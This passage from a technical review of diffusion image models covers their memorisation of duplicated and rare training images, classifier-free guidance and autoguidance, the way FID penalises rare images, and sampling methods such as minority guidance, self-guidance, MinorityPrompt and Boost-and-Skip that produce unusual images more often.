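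This suggests that large models need the whole image mainly while the subject is forming, and can fill in much of the detail locally. But the restricted models weren't strictly local, because information could still spread across the image from layer to layer.

### Duplicated and rare images

The delay before copying is an average over the training set, and some images are much easier to copy than others. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, trained a model on CIFAR-10 after repeating 64 of its images between 2 and 800 times each. Of 50,000 generated images, 16,605 were copies of a repeated image. These repeated images made up about a fifth of the training data but a third of the output, so the model exaggerated their frequency.

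In another experiment, López Amado and colleagues added images to a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, including each one between 1 and 32 times. Some of the added images were very unusual, such as coloured handwritten digits. Among 100,000 generated samples, they found near-copies only of images included about eight times or more, however unusual the image was. If the model had reproduced the frequencies in its training set, an image included once would have appeared about nine times.

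The model had nevertheless stored some of the images it never generated. To detect this, López Amado and colleagues applied the denoiser repeatedly to its own output at a fixed noise level. In the two-number example, this always leads to 0 when s is above 1, but when s is below 1 it leads to one of two values, which approach −1 and +1 as s falls. The highest noise level at which this process still preserves an image measures how firmly the model has stored it.

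For an image that makes up a small share θ of the data and lies at a distance d from everything else, they derive a limit of about

d / √(2 ln(1/θ)).

Doubling the distance doubles the limit, while doubling the number of copies raises it by only about 4% for an image that starts as one in 10,000. An isolated image can therefore be stored firmly after appearing once, but it is unlikely to come up in sampling because it makes up so little of the data. The test flagged 88% of the coloured digits that never appeared in the samples, but only 26% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of images outside the training set.

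A rare image that never appears in ordinary samples may therefore still be in the model, and steering might make the model produce it. This is useful for variety but a risk for privacy and copyright, because a search for copies among ordinary samples would miss the image.

Large text-to-image models also copy. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews studies in which Stable Diffusion reproduced a significant part of its training data, and lists duplication, dataset size and model capacity among the factors researchers have examined. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) describes copying that affects only part of an image. These partial copies are harder to detect, and a measure that compares whole images could count them as new.

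## Guidance and the generation of rare images

Image generators usually exaggerate the prompt's influence at each denoising step, rather than sampling directly from the distribution they have learned for that prompt. This technique, known as guidance, makes images clearer and closer to the prompt but less varied. Some researchers have tried to preserve more variety, while others steer sampling towards images that the model would rarely produce.

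### Classifier-free guidance

The first version of guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, used a separate image classifier to push each step towards the requested class. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the need for the classifier. They deleted the label from a random share of the training examples, such as 10%, so that one network learned to remove noise both with a label and without one. At each sampling step, the software calculates both estimates of the clean image and combines them:

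D_w(x, c) = D(x) + w · [D(x, c) − D(x)].

Here x is the noisy image, c is the label or prompt, and w is the guidance weight. When w = 1, the estimate is the same as the ordinary model's. A larger w pushes the estimate further in the direction that the prompt moves it. Ho and Salimans use weights that are 1 lower than those here, so their ordinary model has a weight of 0. *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the method.

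By Bayes' rule, the ordinary model gives an image a probability proportional to p(x) · p(c|x), where p(x) is how common the image is overall and p(c|x) is the probability that it fits the prompt. Guidance raises the second factor to a power:

p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)^w.

Suppose two kinds of image are equally common overall and fit the prompt with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The model is then 1.5 times as likely to produce the first kind as the second at w = 1, and 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely at w = 5. A large weight therefore favours the clearest examples of a category. For the prompt "a bird", it makes a robin in full view more likely relative to a distant shape that might be an aeroplane. According to the formula, rarity alone carries no penalty, so a larger weight does not make an unusual but unmistakable bird less likely relative to the robin.

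Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The Inception Score in this table is higher when a classifier can label the images confidently, so we expect guidance to raise it. A lower FID means the generated images as a whole are closer to the real ones.

| Weight w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
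| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both scores, but with more guidance, variety fell and FID got worse. Ho and Salimans warn that this loss of variety matters most when parts of the data are already underrepresented.

Guidance doesn't improve every image. *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (2025) shows that it lowers the average of 1/p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the probability that image x belongs to class c. An image with a probability of 0.1 adds 10 to the sum behind this average and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only about 1.1, so the average can fall a lot just because the worst-fitting images become rarer.

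*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) explains that guidance only approximates the reweighted distribution p_w. The software applies the formula separately at every noise level, and noise blurs a distribution. Blurring probabilities and then raising them to a power gives a different result from raising them to the power first. For example, the average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, whose square is 0.25, but the average of their squares is 0.41. The guided steps can therefore overshoot p_w, drop whole kinds of image and produce oversaturated colours.

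### Better images with less loss of variety

Karras and colleagues argue that guidance improves quality for a reason that has little to do with the prompt. Training heavily penalises a model for leaving out any of the data, so the model spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces broken images. The model without a label has a harder task and spreads it even more widely. One ImageNet model had an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without them. Guidance moves the image away from the estimate made without a label, and therefore also towards what the model has learned well.

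Their method, autoguidance, aims to keep this benefit without the extra push towards the prompt. It replaces the estimate without a label with one from a smaller or less trained version of the same model, which gets the same prompt. The implied distribution is

p_weak · (p_main / p_weak)^w.

Suppose real data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the main model has learned a standard deviation of 1.2 and the weaker model 1.5. With w = 2, the formula gives 1.03, which is close to the data. With w = 3, it gives 0.91, which is too narrow, so autoguidance can also remove variety if the weight is too high.

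Karras and colleagues reached record FIDs of 1.01 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and 1.25 at 512 by 512. They also tested the explanation by damaging a good model. Randomly switching off 5% of its units raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. They then guided this damaged model with a weaker version, which had 10% of its units switched off and an FID of 15.00, and the FID fell back to 2.55. For the guidance to work, the weaker model has to make the same kinds of error as the main one, but larger.

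Autoguidance requires developers to train and store a second model. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) avoids this by randomly perturbing the main model at each step to create a temporary worse version.

Developers can also apply classifier-free guidance only at some noise levels. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024) reports that guidance at high noise levels cuts off part of the distribution, while guidance at low levels adds no benefit beyond guidance at middle levels. Restricting guidance to the middle levels improved FID from 2.49 to 1.84 with 16 sampling steps and from 2.27 to 1.70 with 64. It also made much larger guidance weights usable. Halving or doubling the number of steps did not change the best interval, so developers may not need to search for it again when they change the number of steps.

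Matching the real images more closely still leaves rare styles rare, so someone who wants a rare style more often needs a different method.

### Why FID penalises rare images

FID turns each image into a list of features, then compares the averages and spread of those features between generated and real images. For a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

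Consider a collection of portraits in which 10% of people wear glasses. If glasses count as 1 and their absence as 0, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Here are the scores of three models that all make flawless portraits:

| Share of portraits with glasses | Average | Standard deviation | Distance from real portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
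| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The model that never draws glasses gets a better FID score than the one made to draw them half the time. FID can't distinguish a model that produces many good images of a rare kind from one that has failed to learn the data.

Researchers who work on rare images therefore often change which real images they compare against. Um, Lee and Ye (2023), in *Don't Play Favorites*, calculated FID against only the most unusual real images, those whose features were furthest from those of their nearest neighbours. They also used precision, the share of generated images that resemble these unusual ones, and recall, the share of these unusual images that the generated ones cover. This removes the penalty for leaving the common cases, but it can't reward an image unlike anything in the collection. It also depends on how well the features capture what people would find unusual.

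### Minority guidance

Um and colleagues' method, minority guidance, starts from a score for how unusual an image is. To compute the score, the method adds strong noise to the image, uses the model to restore it in a single step and measures how much it has changed. Unusual images change more because the best estimate of the original is an average over possible originals, most of which are common. If 99% of the data are the number 0 and 1% are the number 1, the best estimate under very strong noise is about 0.01 whatever the original was, so a 0 changes by about 0.01 and a 1 by about 0.99.

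Among the CelebA faces, people with hats or glasses scored high and ordinary frontal portraits scored low. Um and colleagues measured the change with a perceptual distance, because simple pixel differences mostly picked out bright, saturated images.

They then sorted the training images by score into between 25 and 100 levels and trained a classifier to predict an image's level from a noisy version of it. During sampling, the classifier steers the image towards the highest levels. The table compares ordinary sampling with minority guidance on four collections, using the most unusual real images as the reference.

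| Images | FID: ordinary | FID: guided | Precision: ordinary | Precision: guided | Recall: ordinary | Recall: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 75.1 | 27.0 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Bedrooms | 62.8 | 41.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet | 17.4 | 13.8 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Brain scans | 21.7 | 19.7 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The output moved closer to the unusual images in all four cases, with little loss of precision except on faces. But recall fell for bedrooms, meaning that the guided images were more unusual on average but covered fewer of the unusual kinds. A method can therefore produce rarer images without producing a more varied set.

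Scans showing severe brain shrinkage were deliberately kept scarce in the brain-scan collection. Generating more examples of such conditions could help train diagnostic software.

### Self-guidance and prompt optimisation

In *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (2024), Um and Ye put the time needed to train the classifier for small ImageNet pictures at 40 days on a V100, an older data-centre chip. Their self-guidance method needs only the diffusion model. At chosen sampling steps, the software estimates the finished image, adds noise to this estimate and restores it. It then adjusts the current noisy image to increase the difference between the estimate and its restored version.

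Strong steering late in the process of generating an image disrupts fine details. When Um and Ye weakened the steering as the noise fell, precision rose from 0.56 to 0.87, while FID against unusual images got only slightly worse, from 34.0 to 37.8. Judged by that FID alone, the stronger steering would look better, even though it produced many more unrealistic images.

Self-guidance brought smaller gains in text-to-image models, so Um and Ye (2024), in *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, developed a version called MinorityPrompt. It adds an artificial word to the end of a prompt such as "A portrait of a dog" and, during sampling, adjusts that word's embedding to make the image less probable for the original prompt. The user's words stay unchanged, which helps preserve their meaning.

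They tested it on 10,000 captions with three versions of Stable Diffusion. The two older versions used a guidance weight of 7.5, which would turn the 1.5 to 1 preference in the earlier example into about 21 to 1. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the images became rarer, with average log-likelihood falling from 1.04 to 0.90 bits per dimension. Their fit to the caption was practically unchanged, and precision against ordinary photographs fell from 0.59 to 0.57. For SDXL-Lightning, a faster version, precision fell more, from 0.53 to 0.48.

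Recall fell slightly in the two older models and rose in SDXL-Lightning, which again suggests that rarity and variety are different goals. To increase variety directly, Um and Ye changed the objective to push images for the same prompt apart. The average similarity within a batch fell from 0.62 to 0.54, and scores for caption fit and predicted human preference were slightly lower.

MinorityPrompt often changed people's age or skin colour when the prompt didn't specify them, which can counteract a model's tendency to draw a "man" as young or a "woman" as white. Um and Ye left FID out of this evaluation because it measures closeness to ordinary photographs. But they still measured precision and recall against those photographs, so some of the lower precision may reflect rarity instead of poor quality.

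### Boost-and-Skip

*Boost-and-Skip* (Um, Kim and Ye, 2025) uses the least compute of these methods and changes only the start of sampling. It begins with noise that varies more than usual, which makes an unusual starting point more likely, and skips the first few denoising steps.

Both changes are necessary. At the highest noise level, almost nothing of an image remains, so the starting point has little influence on the result. For data that follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, their formula gives the variance of the output as

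1 + α²(γ² − 1),

where α is the fraction of the image's signal that remains at the starting step and γ² is the variance of the starting noise. With γ² = 4, the output has a variance of about 1.0003 if α is 0.01, but 1.75 if skipping steps raises α to 0.5. Fresh random noise at each later step helps to correct the errors that the unusual start causes. The method fails with samplers that don't add any.

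Um and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, again using the most unusual real images as the reference:

| Method | FID | Precision | Recall | Seconds per image | Memory per image | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 18.37 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 86 MB | None |
| Minority guidance | 12.47 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 2.27 | 184 MB | Over 16 days |
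| Self-guidance | 11.24 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 2.80 | 387 MB | None |
| Boost-and-Skip | 12.68 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 86 MB | None |

Boost-and-Skip provided about 80% of self-guidance's improvement in FID with no more computation than ordinary sampling. It did less well on bedroom images, with a precision of 0.78 compared with 0.87 for self-guidance. It can also fail abruptly. In one set of tests, quadrupling the variance of the starting noise improved FID from 74 to 24, but multiplying it by nine gave an FID of 219 and a precision of 0.05.

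In the same work, Um and colleagues also tested whether the generated images were useful as training data, which doesn't depend on a choice of reference images. They trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of faces, such as glasses, and tested it on real photographs. Adding 50,000 ordinary generated faces to the training set slightly lowered the network's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, from 0.746 to 0.742. Adding rare faces raised it to 0.757 with self-guidance and 0.755 with Boost-and-Skip. The gains are small, but they suggest that the rare faces contained information that the ordinary ones lacked. This test doesn't show whether an artist would find the images more interesting.

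### Changing the training data instead

Minority guidance and its successors leave the diffusion model's training unchanged. In *Towards Mode Balancing of Generative Models via Diversity Weights*, Berns, Colton and Guckelsberger (2023) instead tried to train a model that produces every kind of image equally often. They chose weights for the training images that maximise the Vendi Score of the weighted collection, then drew training examples according to these weights.

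A set of three identical images and one completely different one has a Vendi Score of about 1.75 when all four have equal weight. Giving the different image a weight of one-half and each of the others one-sixth raises the score to 2, the highest possible for two kinds. Large differences in weight can make a model train on the same few examples over and over, so a second term in the calculation keeps the weights more even.

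Berns and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 0 and 1, with 3,000 images of each digit. The digits were already balanced, so the weights mostly changed the mix of handwriting styles. Neat round 0s and plain straight 1s got low weights, while misshapen 0s, 1s with a foot, and digits with very thick or thin strokes got high weights.

Berns and colleagues used generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. As the weights favoured diversity more strongly, the Vendi Score of the output rose, but precision, recall and ordinary FID all got worse. They describe this as a trade-off between diversity and typicality, meaning how closely an output resembles a typical training example.

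The FID is worse partly because of the choice of target, as in the example with glasses. They therefore also calculated a weighted FID, which applies the training weights to the real images before comparing them with the generated ones. If the weights made half of the real portraits show glasses, a model that drew glasses half the time would get a distance of zero. By this measure, the new models did at least as well as the ordinary one. Weighted FID tests whether a model has reached its new target, but not whether the target was a good choice. For example, a badly drawn digit may get a high weight because its faults make it unlike the others.

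The method would also be hard to apply directly to a large collection because it needs the similarity between every pair of images, which means 36 million entries for 6,000 images and a trillion for a million. In 2023, Berns and colleagues planned to try larger collections and other kinds of model. The later image methods described here pursue a related goal during sampling, so people can use them with existing models. For text, PRISM also changed the training data, but it chose among several answers to each prompt instead of reweighting a whole collection.
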